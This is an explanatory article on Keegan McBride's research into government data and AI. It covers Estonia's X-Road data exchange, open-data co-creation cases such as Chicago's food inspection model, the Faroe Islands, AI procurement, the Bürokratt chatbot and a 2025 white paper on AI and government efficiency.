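# Keegan McBride's research on government data and AI, from TalTech to Oxford and the Tony Blair Institute

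## McBride's career and Estonia's system for sharing government data

Keegan McBride is a scholar of digital government, the field that studies how states use computers, data and networks in their own work. He trained in Estonia, taught at the University of Oxford and now directs science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, which advises political leaders. His work matters to the question of how states use and govern AI because he has approached it as both a researcher and an adviser. At Oxford he worked with Carl Benedikt Frey and Helen Margetts on a programme that studies how the structures of public bureaucracies change when they meet AI systems, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy*. At the Tony Blair Institute he writes about AI as a matter of competition between states. Before either of these roles, he spent several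 years studying how a government should share the data it holds with people outside it or among its own offices.

McBride comes from Washington State and worked as a software engineer, connecting back-end systems, before he became an academic. He took both of his graduate degrees at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech). He defended his master's thesis in e-governance, *Government as a Platform*, on 6 June 2017 in the Department of Software Science. For his doctorate he moved to the Ragnar Nurkse Department of Innovation and Governance, which is part of TalTech's business and governance school and works on public administration. He defended his dissertation, *Open Government Data Co-Created Public Services*, on 9 June 2020, with Tarmo Kalvet as supervisor. According to a CV from his doctoral years, ETIS's *Keegan David Braun Mc Bride*, he also managed GovAiLab, a group in TalTech's School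 of Information Technologies, advised Estonia's open data portal, and helped the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, with a report on AI in government.

By April 2021 McBride was at the Hertie School in Berlin, which announced his outside fellowship in *Keegan McBride joins Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government* (2021). By May 2024 he was a lecturer in AI, government and policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, where he ran one of the master's courses. The AI Summit London's *Keegan McBride* listed him as a senior policy advisor at the Tony Blair Institute in 2025. Jakob Mökander was the institute's science and technology director on 25 March 2025, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee for *Financing and Scaling UK science and technology* (2025). McBride held the post by 1 June 2026, the date of his talk in the Oxford Internet Institute's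 *Tech Geopolitics* (2026). Biographies at CNAS (*Dr. Keegan McBride*), a Washington security think tank, and at Lawfare (*Keegan McBride*) still placed him at Oxford in 2026, but they are out of date.

### Open data and data exchange

McBride wrote both his master's and doctoral theses about open government data (OGD), data that a government publishes for anyone to use and reuse. His doctorate is not about X-Road, the system Estonia is famous for, through which its agencies query each other's records. In his master's thesis, McBride treats the state as a platform that releases datasets on which outsiders build services. His case was a real-estate application in Tallinn, one of six pilots in the European project OpenGovIntelligence. He ran the Estonian pilot, from the workshops through the start of coding. The aim was co-creation, in which officials design and build a public service together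 with citizens, firms or other outside groups.

X-Road is a data-exchange layer, meaning shared software and rules that let separate organisations request records from each other securely without pooling them in one database. Open data is published for anyone to use, and mostly consists of different information. A government can put a list of public buildings on a website but not a person's tax debts, though another agency may have a lawful reason to ask about them. A country can do well at data exchange and badly at open data, or the reverse. McBride's 2018 paper on Estonia, which the University of Oxford lists in *Dr Keegan McBride*, is titled "Leader in e-Government, Laggard in Open Data".

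Data exchange was the setting for McBride's open-data research, and he also wrote some papers specifically about it. He studied the Faroe Islands, which adopted X-Road. dblp's list of his publications includes a 2022 comparison of data-exchange platforms in twenty countries. Margus Freudenthal, a co-author of that comparison, had drafted the first version of X-Road's architecture specification.

### How a request crosses X-Road

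The name X-Road now refers to the software, which other countries also run, and X-tee to Estonia's national system. Each Estonian agency keeps its own register. Anto Veldre, an analyst at the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), which runs X-tee, compares the system to a network of pipes in *Introduction of X-tee* (2016). Membership connects a member to the pipes, but no data flows until the member has an agreement with a particular supplier. In his example, a town that wants to return stray cats to their owners signs a contract with RIA, then an agreement with the pet register, which can match a microchip to an owner, and another with the population register. For the agreement with the population register, the town has to show that it needs personal data to carry out a public task.

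Veldre also mentions the query that a police officer makes from a patrol car. Suppose the officer has stopped a driver and wants to know whether the driver holds a valid licence. With his account and the official architecture specification, X-Road (2015), one can follow the request from end to end:

1. The officer logs in to the police's own information system. The police have to establish who the officer is, because X-Road itself authenticates only organisations. The officer's identity travels inside the request.
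2. The officer chooses a ready-made query, since X-tee permits no free-form searches. The police system passes it to the police's security server, a gateway through which a member's X-Road traffic runs.
3. That server signs the request with the police's digital key and opens an encrypted connection directly to the security server of the agency that keeps the licence register. Each server proves its identity to the other with a certificate, a digital credential from an authority that both trust.
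4. The licence register's side checks whether the police have permission to make this query. Offering a service on X-Road gives no other member the right to use it. If the police have that right, an adapter translates the request for the local database.
5. The answer returns over the same direct connection with the licence agency's signature. Both security servers log the messages, and a time-stamping authority then certifies the log entries in batches.

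The signatures and time stamps give each party evidence of what the other sent and when. The police and the licence agency exchange data through requests and answers, without swapping registers or keeping synchronised copies. Some X-tee services also let a member write to a register, for instance when someone moves house.

No central machine handles the officer's question. X-Road's central server distributes the list of members and trusted authorities, and security servers keep a copy. If the central server fails, they can work from that copy only until it expires. They also stop forwarding messages if time-stamping has failed for too long.

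Veldre writes that X-tee records every request and chains the entries cryptographically, so that nobody can add a false one later. This is how Estonia runs the system, but another country that installs X-Road does not automatically get the same audit trail. Under the software's security specification, X-Road (2019), an administrator can turn off the logging of message contents or install a security server with no message log at all. By default, the server deletes archived records from its database after thirty days, and each organisation must arrange its own long-term storage.

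Estonians can read part of that trail themselves. *A case study of the public sector digital ecosystem in Estonia*, by Mihkel Solvak of the University of Tartu and Ave Lauringson of the e-Estonia Briefing Centre, explains that people can log in to the state portal with an electronic identity and see which organisations have queried their data. They have to find out for themselves why an organisation looked.

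This system supports what Estonians call the once-only principle, under which people give the state a piece of information once and agencies then get it from each other. The population register holds home addresses, for example, so a town that needs to know whether someone lives there can query the register instead of sending out a form. "From a citizen's point of view, it's all the same government," Taavi Ploompuu of RIA told Hirdaramani (2024) for *Estonia's X-Road*. The principle would be hard to follow without the personal code that Estonia issues to every resident, which serves as a common key across registers. Solvak and Lauringson note that this common key makes data easier to misuse as well as to link. They count linkable records and an exchange network among the preconditions for Estonia's next project, in which AI would detect when someone needs a service and offer it before they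 apply.

By Solvak and Lauringson's count, X-tee traffic grew from 270,000 queries in January 2004 to 255 million in January 2024. In *X-Road Insights*, an analysis of the public logs, the software company Nortal counts 3.87 billion requests between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 21 million a day. Nortal may have treated the logs differently from Solvak and Lauringson, so the growth since 2024 is less certain than the scale of the traffic. Query counts also don't measure benefit. e-Estonia's *X-Road*, an official promotional page, puts the saving at more than 1,345 years of working time annually but shows no calculation.

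### Why Estonia kept its registers apart

The usual explanation begins with an illegal private "superdatabase" put together by a man named Imre Perli, which Estonian television reported on 26 September 1996. The broadcast showed a search for a home address by the owner's name, and the prime minister's financial obligations. In November a newspaper reported that a CD-ROM with information on hundreds of thousands of people was on sale for about 50,000 kroons. The data came from the tax department, the social affairs ministry, two mobile telephone companies and other sources. Juri Kaljundi forwarded the news agency reports to a mailing list at the time, and they survive as *Data leak in Estonia* (1996). In one of them a senior police official admits that criminals were sometimes better informed than the police.

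According to Veldre's later account, Estonia never officially recognised the leak and never sued those behind it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the reports that Kaljundi preserved. Siim Kallas, the acting prime minister, told reporters that the cabinet was shocked and that the interior minister had known for two months. The Tallinn police opened a criminal case on 12 November, but they opened it over the leak itself, not against a person, and said that Perli was not a suspect. Veldre may therefore still be right that nobody was taken to court over it.

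The leak can be read as at least as good an argument for controlling and recording access to data as for distributed storage. The information in the combined file came from many separate institutions, and keeping their registers apart had not stopped someone from copying them and joining the copies. Kallas said that the government still had to establish through which channels, and through whom, the data had got out. One of the system's developers drew a similar lesson in VentureBeat's *How Estonia paved the way for e-government*, saying that the country needed a system to prevent this kind of abuse. Veldre takes the leak as a lesson about the danger of central databases, and the combined file certainly was dangerous.

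Estonia also had separate registers well before 1996. Hirdaramani, citing the public administration scholars Rainer Kattel and Ines Mergel, reports that each ministry developed its own IT after independence in 1991. By the end of the decade, the state's registers had many different legal owners, ran on different database software and lacked standard interfaces, according to X-Road's own history, *Project "X-tee" or "Ristmik"*. Merging them would have been expensive, and Veldre recalls that the price of central systems seemed unbearable in the 1990s. He also argues that data is power and that a democracy should spread power out. Estonia chose distributed storage partly on principle and partly because its registers were already separate.

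Estonian officials were discussing a data exchange system by about 1998. A pilot in 2000 connected three databases, and national deployment began on 17 December 2001. The engineers mostly applied existing internet technology to government. The Faroe Islands put the software into production in 2016, and Finland and Estonia linked their national systems in February 2018.

### What X-Road does not do

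Organisations use X-Road to exchange data under agreements, not to publish it. Much of its purpose is to prevent people without an agreement, such as journalists or app developers, from looking into the population register. Estonia does publish X-tee's operational logs as open data. Anyone can download them and count the requests, as Nortal did, but the personal records those requests fetched stay with the organisations that exchanged them.

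X-Road also does not make data accurate. Its guarantee of "data integrity" means that nobody has altered a message on the way. If the population register has the wrong address for someone, X-Road will deliver the wrong address, signed and time-stamped, to every agency that requests it. The once-only principle makes such mistakes harder to catch, because people who fill in fewer forms have fewer chances to notice them. Veldre's remedy is to keep each fact in one original register, so that two databases cannot disagree about it. This rule depends on officials following it, and it does not work across borders, because another state has its own original registers. When Finland and Estonia connected their population registers, Joonas Heiter of RIA told Hirdaramani, they found people who had declared themselves resident in both Helsinki and Tallinn and were drawing benefits from both cities. Connecting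 the registers revealed the conflict but could not determine where those people lived.

Storing data in separate registers limits what a thief can take from any one of them, but each agency still has to guard its own. In one later case, a man in Estonia illegally downloaded identity photographs from a state database. RIA's director general explained in *The Police and Border Guard Board and the Information System Authority stopped the illegal downloading of data* that the man needed each person's name and personal code to make the system treat him as that person fetching their own picture.

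## Research at TalTech on open data and data exchange, 2016 to 2020

In his master's thesis, McBride asked how open government data can contribute to the co-creation of new public services. The idea that users help make a service comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who noticed in the 1970s that police forces achieved more where residents cooperated with them. McBride calls this user involvement coproduction and regards it as part of every public service. In co-creation, outsiders also help make the service.

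He and his colleagues adopted a broad definition of a public service from the European Commission, which covers anything offered to the general public to create public value, whoever provides it. A company or a single programmer can therefore create a public service without official approval. McBride concludes that a government that releases data takes part in co-creation even if it never meant to. On that view, every useful application built on public data is co-created, so with definitions this broad, part of the thesis's answer is true by definition. The more informative questions are what gets officials and outsiders to work together and whether their services are better for it, and McBride looked for answers in case studies.

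### Chicago's food inspection model

In *Co-creating an Open Government Data Driven Public Service* (2018), McBride, Aavik and colleagues describe one of very few existing examples, which they found in Chicago. The city had about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food establishments, most of them due for two inspections a year. Inspectors found a critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature, in roughly 15% of inspections, and the city wanted to reach those kitchens sooner.

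Chicago had won $1 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies to build a predictive analytics platform, on condition that the software be open source. Its Department of Innovation and Technology lacked a full data science team. The Civic Consulting Alliance, which arranges free professional help for the city, brought in data scientists from the insurer Allstate, whose staff could spend up to 10% of their working time on such projects. The Allstate team picked food inspections from the city's list of ideas, partly because they knew the records were on the open data portal. Health officials hesitated, but they had heard that an earlier model for predicting rodent outbreaks worked well.

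The first version failed because the health department and Allstate misunderstood each other about how inspections work. For the second, the department drew up a list of technical terms, and a staff member who knew data analysis explained the inspection process to the developers.

The finished model estimates the probability *p* that an inspection will find at least one critical violation. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors:

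log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The predictors include past violations, the time since the last inspection, alcohol and tobacco licences, the inspector, the temperature, and nearby burglaries and sanitation complaints. The manager who assigns inspectors sees the scores in a web application and sends inspectors to the riskiest places first. Every establishment still gets its visit, so the model changes only the order of inspections.

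The trial was a simulation. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors made 1,637 visits in their usual order in September and October 2014 and found critical violations at 258 establishments. Analysts then reordered the same visits by predicted risk. Inspectors had found 141 of the 258 (55%) in the first half of the period. In the simulated order, they would have found 178 (69%) in that time, and would have found violations about seven and a half days earlier on average. The new order would not have increased the total number of violations found, as Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* notes.

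The simulation depends on the assumption that a kitchen with a violation in late October would also have had it in early September. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, doubted this because they found that temperature violations were more common in summer. They also found that violation rates rose in both routine and complaint inspections after the city started using the model in early 2015, although complaint inspections should have found fewer violations if inspectors were catching problems sooner. Health officials told them that other changes to the inspection programme could explain the rise. It is therefore unclear whether Chicago achieved anything like the simulated gain of seven and a half days in practice.

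The inspector variable was also a problem. To protect inspectors' identities, the city sorted them into six groups named after colours. The purple group cited critical violations in about 41% of its inspections and the brown group in about 2%. Kannan and colleagues report coefficients of 1.555 for purple and −1.306 for brown, so a restaurant linked to a purple inspector had about 17 times (e^2.861) the odds of an otherwise identical restaurant linked to a brown one. A critical violation at the restaurant's last inspection multiplied its odds by only about 1.5.

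In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) compared restaurants visited by different groups of inspectors and concluded that the inspectors' habits explained the gap. Since each inspector works in a limited part of the city, the model moved whole districts up or down the list. In two of Chicago's nine regions, inspectors following the new order would have found violations at least ten days later than the city average. Singh and colleagues got fairer results by using the model only to reorder each inspector's own visits.

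The inspector variable also weakens the case as an example of what open data can do. McBride and colleagues quote a city report's claim that every variable in the model was on the open data portal, but the City of Chicago now excludes weather and inspector data from that claim. The inspector variable, the most influential predictor, came from internal records that the city has released only in grouped form.

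Openness did help outsiders examine the model. McBride and colleagues' main example of a citizen's contribution is a programmer who proposed a different algorithm in February 2017. Its average gain was 7.79 days, less than half a day better than the existing model's, and the city was still reviewing it. Kannan's and Singh's teams contributed more by exposing the inspector problem, and they relied on Chicago's published data and code to do so.

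### Six factors from one success

McBride and colleagues interviewed six people for 15 to 40 minutes each, starting with Tom Schenk, the city's chief data officer and the main person behind the project. Many of them called the circumstances a "perfect storm", which the researchers broke down into six factors. One was motivated stakeholders, meaning Allstate's volunteers and the other partners. Another was innovative leaders, meaning Schenk and Gerrin Butler, the director of food protection, who backed the project before she understood how such a model would work. The other four were good communication, an existing data portal, external funding and agile development, in which a team builds and tests in short rounds and corrects mistakes as it goes. The journal version, *How does open government data driven co-creation occur*, lists the same six factors.

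All of these are plausible, but one success cannot show that any of them was necessary. Another city may have had a good portal, a grant and an enthusiastic chief data officer and still failed. The evidence is strongest for communication, because it improved between the failed first version and the working second one, while the portal, the grant and the leaders stayed much the same. McBride and colleagues question whether external funding would matter if a company or a citizen took the lead, and they acknowledge that a single case limits how far the findings generalise.

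McBride and colleagues could have compared Chicago with Montgomery County, Maryland. The county hired a company, Open Data Nation, to adapt Chicago's code, then stopped the trial for what they call political reasons. They interviewed someone from the county but did not work out which of the six factors it lacked. Political support is not one of the six, although a lack of it seems to have ended the only attempt they examined to copy Chicago's model.

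### The Tallinn property service and the COPS framework

McBride helped build a service in Tallinn, which let him follow its development from the start. A foreign researcher living in Estonia had noticed that property websites gave the size, condition and price of a flat but little about its surroundings. The university set out to build a site where people could enter an address and see information about crime, car crashes, schools, public transport and the building itself. The first plan drew on eleven data sources and was intended initially for foreigners moving to the city.

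The government supplied data and took part in a design workshop but otherwise gave little support, because officials believed that only a government should provide public services. From this pilot, McBride, Toots and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Open Government Data Driven Co-creation* that effective co-creation needs a new understanding of each party's role, with users as collaborators instead of customers.

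The pilot was also one of five tests of the COPS ("co-created OGD-driven public services") framework. McBride, Maarja Toots, Tarmo Kalvet and Robert Krimmer present it in the opening chapter of *Governance Models for Creating Public Value in Open Data Initiatives*, edited by Rodríguez Bolívar, Bwalya and Reddick (2019). In the framework, officials and outsiders work together to identify a need, then design, build and evaluate a service, and repeat the cycle. They release a minimum viable product early, with just enough in it for people to try, and use people's reactions to guide the next round.

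The other pilots were a Flemish dashboard of industrial pollution, an Irish service with live marine data, a Lithuanian portal for businesses in Vilnius, and a British tool for reviewing job centres in Trafford.

| Proposition | What happened in the five pilots |
|---|---|
| Co-created services can turn open data into public value | Each pilot produced a service for a public need |
| Context influences the results | Scarce or poor data held back Estonia and Lithuania |
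| Anyone, even a single citizen, can take the lead | Public bodies started four pilots and a university led the fifth |
| Developers should release a minimal version early | Only the Estonian and British teams did so and then improved it in rounds |
| Developers should seek users' input at every stage | All five involved users in design and evaluation, but only Estonia, Ireland and the UK had strong user involvement in building |
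| The service should change quickly in response to feedback | The Estonian and British services were more responsive and had more use |

McBride and his co-authors conclude that the results seem to support the propositions, but the support is uneven. For the first proposition, they mostly report each pilot's aims and do not measure the benefit to the public. No individual citizen led any of the pilots. The last three propositions are advice, and testing advice requires comparing teams that followed it with teams that did not. The Estonian and British teams followed more of it and had more engaged users, but they also published their code, and their services differed from the others in subject and audience. The chapter gives no usage figures.

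All five teams sought users' input, so the study cannot show whether co-created services work better than others. The pilots were also unfinished, the sample was small, and the researchers had helped to run one of the cases. They acknowledge several of these limits. The COPS framework is best read as a reasoned method for building co-created services, one that the five teams found workable to varying degrees.

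### Action research on Estonia's open data

The Tallinn team had struggled with missing and poor data, which no single application could fix. McBride, Olesk and colleagues (2020) report an attempt to improve open data across Estonia through action research, in which researchers intervene in what they study. They define the performance of an open data system as the supply of data, the use of data, and the communication and links between suppliers and users. The links matter because an agency can publish many files without knowing what anyone needs, and a programmer who needs a particular file may not know whom to ask.

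The team encouraged transparency and co-creation and tried to change the system's feedback loops. In the COPS chapter, McBride and his co-authors had already listed missing feedback between government and citizens as a barrier. For example, an agency that publishes little data may have few users, so hardly anyone reports errors or asks for more, and the agency sees no reason to publish more. If users can easily request a dataset and get an answer, the loop can run the other way, with better data attracting more users, whose corrections and requests improve the data further. Both are positive loops in the technical sense, since each round strengthens the original change.

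McBride and colleagues report that the performance of Estonia's open data increased. McBride advised the national open data portal and was for a time its chief technical lead, as he told ERR News in *Researcher on Faroese e-Government and the Estonian experience*. Such close involvement with the subject being studied is normal in action research, but it makes outside measurements more valuable.

Estonia rose from 27th in the European Open Data Maturity ranking in 2018 to 13th in 2019 and 5th in 2020, and it has stayed near the top since. In *Exploring Estonia's Open Government Data Development as a Journey towards Excellence*, Rajamäe-Soosaar and Nikiforova (2024) attribute this progress mainly to a more usable portal and changes in the law. McBride worked on the portal, so this fits his team's account, but the legal changes could have raised Estonia's score even if the feedback loops had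 stayed the same.

The ranking is also a weak measure for this purpose. It relies on a questionnaire that each country's representatives fill in, and its organisers revised the method in 2019, when Estonia made its first big jump. An OECD index based on data from 2018 and 2019 placed Estonia only 24th of 32 countries. Estonia came 7th for the accessibility of its data but scored 0.31 out of 1 for government support for reuse. In terms of McBride's definition, Estonia was then better at supplying data than at encouraging its use.

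Progress since 2020 has been mostly at the national level. Rajamäe-Soosaar and Nikiforova found that only the larger local governments publish data in machine-readable formats, while smaller ones lack the knowledge and money. This matters for McBride's argument because he and his co-authors suspected in the COPS chapter that citizens engage most with local data.

### Feedback loops in data exchange

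McBride also applied the idea of feedback to the systems that connect government offices. He and his co-authors presented *On positive feedback loops in digital government architecture* (McBride, Kütt and colleagues, 2019) at a conference in Cyprus in November 2019. On X-tee, for example, when one agency connects a useful register, others have a reason to join. Some of them bring registers of their own, which makes joining more attractive to the next agency. An agency that can fetch records electronically also has less reason to collect them on paper forms. Its services come to depend on the exchange, and it wants more registers connected.

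Such a loop could explain the enormous growth in X-tee's traffic, but so could a legal duty to use the system. The loop also needs existing registers to get started, and Estonia had plenty when it built X-tee.

### The Faroe Islands

For *Sailing Towards Digitalization When It Doesn't Make Cents* (McBride, 2019), McBride spent three weeks in the Faroe Islands and conducted 23 interviews. The islands, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark with about 50,000 people, adopted X-Road under the name Heldin, after a ram's-horn tool for binding hay. When McBride visited, they had no central register of patients, businesses or residents.

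The Faroese government expected digitalisation to cut costs and bureaucracy, make administration more efficient and empower citizens. McBride found that digitalisation was unlikely to pay for itself. A small country needs much of the same software and legal work as a large one but has far fewer users to spread the cost over. The Faroe Islands had also already made some of the easier savings, as most people there had not needed to file an income tax return since the 1980s.

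Officials had other reasons to continue. McBride told ERR News that the islands might lose money on some digital services but regarded them as an investment in the future. Many Faroese hoped for independence from Denmark, and Danish banks had caused some alarm by withdrawing the infrastructure for the Danish digital identity that the islands used. Private firms provided about a third of the programme's funding, and McBride thought the work could revive the local technology sector. Lilly Dam Hanssen, who managed the project, says in X-Road's *Empowering citizens and business in the Faroe Islands through interoperability* that the government wanted a standard way for institutions to share data and a complete overview of who was sharing what with whom.

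McBride concluded that no one can take a technology from one place and expect it to work in another without understanding the new setting. The exchange software seems to have moved fairly easily. According to X-Road, whose parent institute counts the Faroes as a partner, Heldin had connected 34 institutions and had no failures after three years. Digital identity was harder to introduce. It required new legislation, and McBride said the biggest barrier to issuing a personal identification code was that people had equated it with the mark of the devil.

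Heldin carried only 37 services then, about one per institution. Hanssen expected more once the citizens' portal opened. If she was right, the portal would give institutions a reason to connect more of their data, and the loop that had helped Estonia could begin on a smaller scale.

Two countries that use the same software are not automatically connected, and even linked systems, like those of Estonia and Finland, can hold conflicting records. Exchanging data across borders requires agreement between administrations as well as compatible systems. McBride's co-author Olesk (2020) treats this exchange as an example of how complex collaborative digital government is in her doctoral thesis, *Koostööl põhineva digitaalse valitsemise keerukus*.

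The Faroes have continued to digitalise. Nordregio's *Remote yet connected* (2026) describes a highly connected society with digital public services, smart street lighting and sensors in elderly care. That is much of what the islands' officials hoped for, but it does not show whether the programme has ever saved them money.

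## AI inside government and state capacity, 2019 to 2025

While finishing his doctorate on open data, McBride helped the OECD write a guide to AI for civil servants. The four authors worked on it for ten months, according to their launch post, *Report Launch*. They found that 50 countries, counting the European Union as one, had or planned a national AI strategy, and that 36 of these covered the government's own use of AI. They also cite a review of nearly 1,700 AI studies that found only 59 about the public sector.

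Berryhill, Heang and colleagues (2019), in *Hello, World*, advised officials to start with a problem rather than the technology. Officials should learn what people need from a service, break the service into tasks, and ask whether AI would do any of them better than a simpler tool. Accurx, a British start-up, set out to improve antibiotic prescribing with machine learning, but found a more effective business in text messages that got more patients to their appointments. Where AI does fit, the guide advises officials to check the data first, give staff protected room to experiment, and train managers well enough to question a supplier.

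This advice has held up better than the description of AI that accompanied it. Berryhill and colleagues wrote that all AI was narrow, able to do only specific tasks, and that general AI "remains in the realm of science fiction". They cited surveys in which many researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within about 45 years. A single model can now write, code and interpret images, and by 2025 McBride was writing about states racing towards artificial general intelligence.

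The change also affects the practical advice. In 2019 an agency had to check whether it held enough data to train a system. It can now use a model that someone else has trained, so a lack of training data stops fewer projects. Accurate records matter as much as before, because a model that can explain pension law has no record of what a particular claimant has paid in.

The guide's foreword also repeated a 2017 estimate that AI could free nearly a third of public servants' time within a few years. The figures that governments and their advisers published in 2026 were mostly counts of projects and contracts, which don't show whether staff have gained that time.

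### Buying AI

Governments buy much of their AI from companies. In *Towards a Systematic Understanding on the Challenges of Procuring Artificial Intelligence*, McBride, van Noordt and colleagues (2021) examined official guidelines from Estonia, the Netherlands, Serbia and the United Kingdom to learn what makes AI harder to buy than other technology. McBride (2023) listed 14 challenges in four groups, with 22 possible remedies, in a presentation to an EU webinar. The study became a 2024 chapter by McBride and colleagues in a research handbook on public management and AI.

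| Group | Challenges | One proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement process | Market knowledge, trade secrecy, service needs, structure | Check before the tender whether AI is the best solution |
| Data | Availability, ownership, governance, infrastructure | State in the contract that the administration keeps its data |
| AI model | Quality, transparency, bias | Require documents on how the system works and what data it uses |
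| Organisational capacity | Technical, organisational and individual skills | Train staff and give them sample procurements |

Transparency had already proved difficult in practice. McBride quotes an account of an American study in which two researchers filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programs that 42 agencies were using. Only one jurisdiction handed over the algorithm and details of its development. Most of the others had no access to the algorithm themselves, though a clause in the original contract could have given it to them.

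Guidelines record what officials think can go wrong and what they recommend, but not whether the remedies work. McBride ended his presentation by asking whether the guidelines are useful at all. Evidence from American cities suggests that they would miss many acquisitions, since better tender documents don't help when a city gets AI without a tender. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, which reports interviews with 18 employees in seven cities, found that cities often acquire AI outside conventional procurement. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) recount in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* that Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans, so the deal avoided the city's usual process.

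The sums involved have grown since McBride's study. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026), the UK awarded 521 public contracts for AI in 2025, worth £1.17 billion, twice what it spent in 2024.

### Bürokratt

Estonia has tried to build a single AI assistant through which people could use all its public services. The government published its vision for the assistant, called Bürokratt, in February 2020. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU site on shared government technology, people would speak to it in Estonian on an ordinary smartphone, and a session would typically begin with a notification from the state. For instance, the assistant might tell someone that their passport was about to expire and offer to renew it.

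By 2024 Bürokratt was a chatbot that answered questions on the websites of ministries that had chosen to use it. In his TalTech doctoral thesis, *Digital Transformation*, Dreyling (2024) describes providing services through the chatbot as a later goal. The Information System Authority's *Artificial Intelligence* page still presents Bürokratt as a way to find information, with a human representative taking over when it gets stuck. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025, since updated) reports that it was running in 22 public-sector service environments as of March 2026 and that most of them reported positive effects, but gives no figures for those effects. Bürokratt's operators track how many questions get a correct answer, but they accept that a correct answer may not satisfy the person who asked.

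*Navigating the AI Maze* (2024), a paper on the project, has four authors, with Dreyling first and McBride second. Dreyling states in his thesis that he did most of the work, including collecting and analysing the data, so the paper is better evidence of his research than of McBride's. He draws on the paper to propose a technical and organisational architecture that takes account of social, legal and strategic considerations.

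For another TalTech thesis, Ruiz (2025) interviewed eight people involved with Bürokratt. She concluded that Estonia's digital infrastructure and ambition had helped the project, while limited data, scarce resources and poorly aligned governance had held it back.

Her findings bear on a central argument of McBride's later work, that data exchange is a foundation for AI in government. A chatbot that explains parental benefit needs only the text of public websites, but one that applies for the benefit must identify the user, fetch the child's record from one register and the parent's earnings from another, prove it is authorized to see both, and log what it did. Estonia already had X-Road and a national digital identity for these tasks. Bürokratt runs in the state's cloud and uses the state's login service, so no agency has to solve identity and data protection alone, as Apolitical's *Bürokratt*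 explains.

The foundation saves work, and the more ambitious assistant could hardly operate without something like it. But Estonia had one of the best such foundations anywhere, and six years after the vision paper its assistant still mainly answered questions.

### The 2025 white paper on efficiency

McBride set out a fuller version of this argument with three co-authors in 2025. *Government Efficiency in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Solvak and colleagues, 2025) argues that efficient government and democratic government support each other. Two of his co-authors have a stake in the subject, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Andres Raieste, the lead author, runs the public-sector business of Nortal, which sells the kind of system that governments would buy if they followed the paper's advice. Ott Velsberg is the chief data and AI officer of the Estonian government, and Estonia is the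 paper's main example of success. McBride had previously worked with Nortal on a study of proactive services in Austria, Estonia and New Zealand, which he describes in the Oxford Internet Institute's *How to build a proactive digital government*.

Raieste and colleagues judge a government by three outcomes. Operational efficiency means getting more or better services from the same resources, or the same services from fewer. State capacity is the ability to design policies and carry them out, from collecting taxes to enforcing the law. Public trust also helps the other two, since people who trust the state cooperate more readily and cost less to deal with. "System-level efficiency" is progress on all three at once, measured against the most the system could achieve. Raieste and colleagues don't say how to calculate that maximum, so nobody could use the definition to score countries against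 each other.

Four constraints limit what a government can achieve:

- **Complexity:** tangled systems are hard to change and fail more often.
- **Resilience:** services have to keep running through a cyberattack, a disaster or a surge in demand.
- **Sustainability:** the state must be able to pay for a system, staff it and adapt it for years.
- **Digital sovereignty:** the state needs control over its data and systems, including the freedom to leave a supplier.

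A single central system may be cheap to run, but if it fails, everything that depends on it fails too. Separate systems limit the damage but are harder to govern.

The roadmap has three stages. A country first builds reliable registers, digital identity, data exchange and a tool that shows people who has looked at their data. It then connects agencies within fields such as health and justice, and agrees on common definitions so that a record means the same thing in each office.

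The second stage also changes how services reach people. Many governments have tried to bundle the services a person needs after an event such as a birth, but Raieste and colleagues report that many of these programmes stalled because agencies could not agree on who owned the bundle or paid for it. They propose that each agency offer a few standard functions, such as confirming eligibility or issuing a payment, and that an AI agent combine them for each person. This avoids the negotiation, but if the agent wrongly combines correct results, no agency has made the mistake and it is unclear who is responsible. Raieste and colleagues want auditors to examine how the agent used data and why it acted, but they do not settle who would compensate the person affected.

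The last stage is "cyberocracy", or rule by information. Raieste and colleagues take the idea from a 2008 paper by David Ronfeldt and Danielle Varda, and Ronfeldt also reviewed their white paper. At this stage the government adjusts policy to live data, so a tax rate might change automatically when an industry struggles. Raieste and colleagues recognise that democratic deliberation takes time, and they suggest that elected officials approve such rules in advance and that citizens vote more often online.

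This part is speculation, and such methods also appeal to governments that are not democracies. In April 2025 McBride commented for a *Financial Times* story, listed by the Oxford Internet Institute, about a Gulf state that expected AI to speed up its lawmaking by 70%. Experts quoted in the story doubted the technology's reliability.

### Choosing between fixed rules and AI

The most usable part of the white paper is its guidance on automation. Where the law is clear and the data are well structured, a government should use fixed rules, because they give the same result every time and auditors can trace each decision. It should use AI where nobody can write out all the criteria in advance, or where the material is too large or messy for rules. If officials cannot explain or audit an AI system's decisions, they should not use it at scale without a person in the loop.

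Suppose a law grants €300 a month to residents whose illness keeps them from full-time work, minus half of anything they earn above €200. A woman who earns €400 a month applies and attaches a long letter from her doctor.

1. She logs in with her digital identity. The benefits agency fetches her address from the population register and her earnings from the tax authority.
2. Fixed rules confirm that she is a resident and calculate what she would receive: 300 − 0.5 × (400 − 200) = €200.
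3. An AI model reads the doctor's letter, marks the passages about her ability to work and suggests whether the claim looks straightforward.
4. An official reads those passages and decides whether she meets the medical condition. The system records the model's suggestion and the official's reasons.
5. If the official accepts the claim, the fixed rules issue the payment. If not, she gets reasons that she can appeal against.

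The AI model never sets the amount or refuses anyone. Raieste and colleagues would sometimes go further and let a model approve simple, low-risk claims by itself, with a logged explanation. A wrong approval costs the state money, but it is easier to correct than a wrong refusal. But people whose claims the model does not clear will wait longer, and they may share a trait the model has learned to associate with risk. Chicago's food inspection model only changed the order of inspections, yet it still treated some districts worse because of which inspectors had worked there.

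### Whether democracy is the most efficient system

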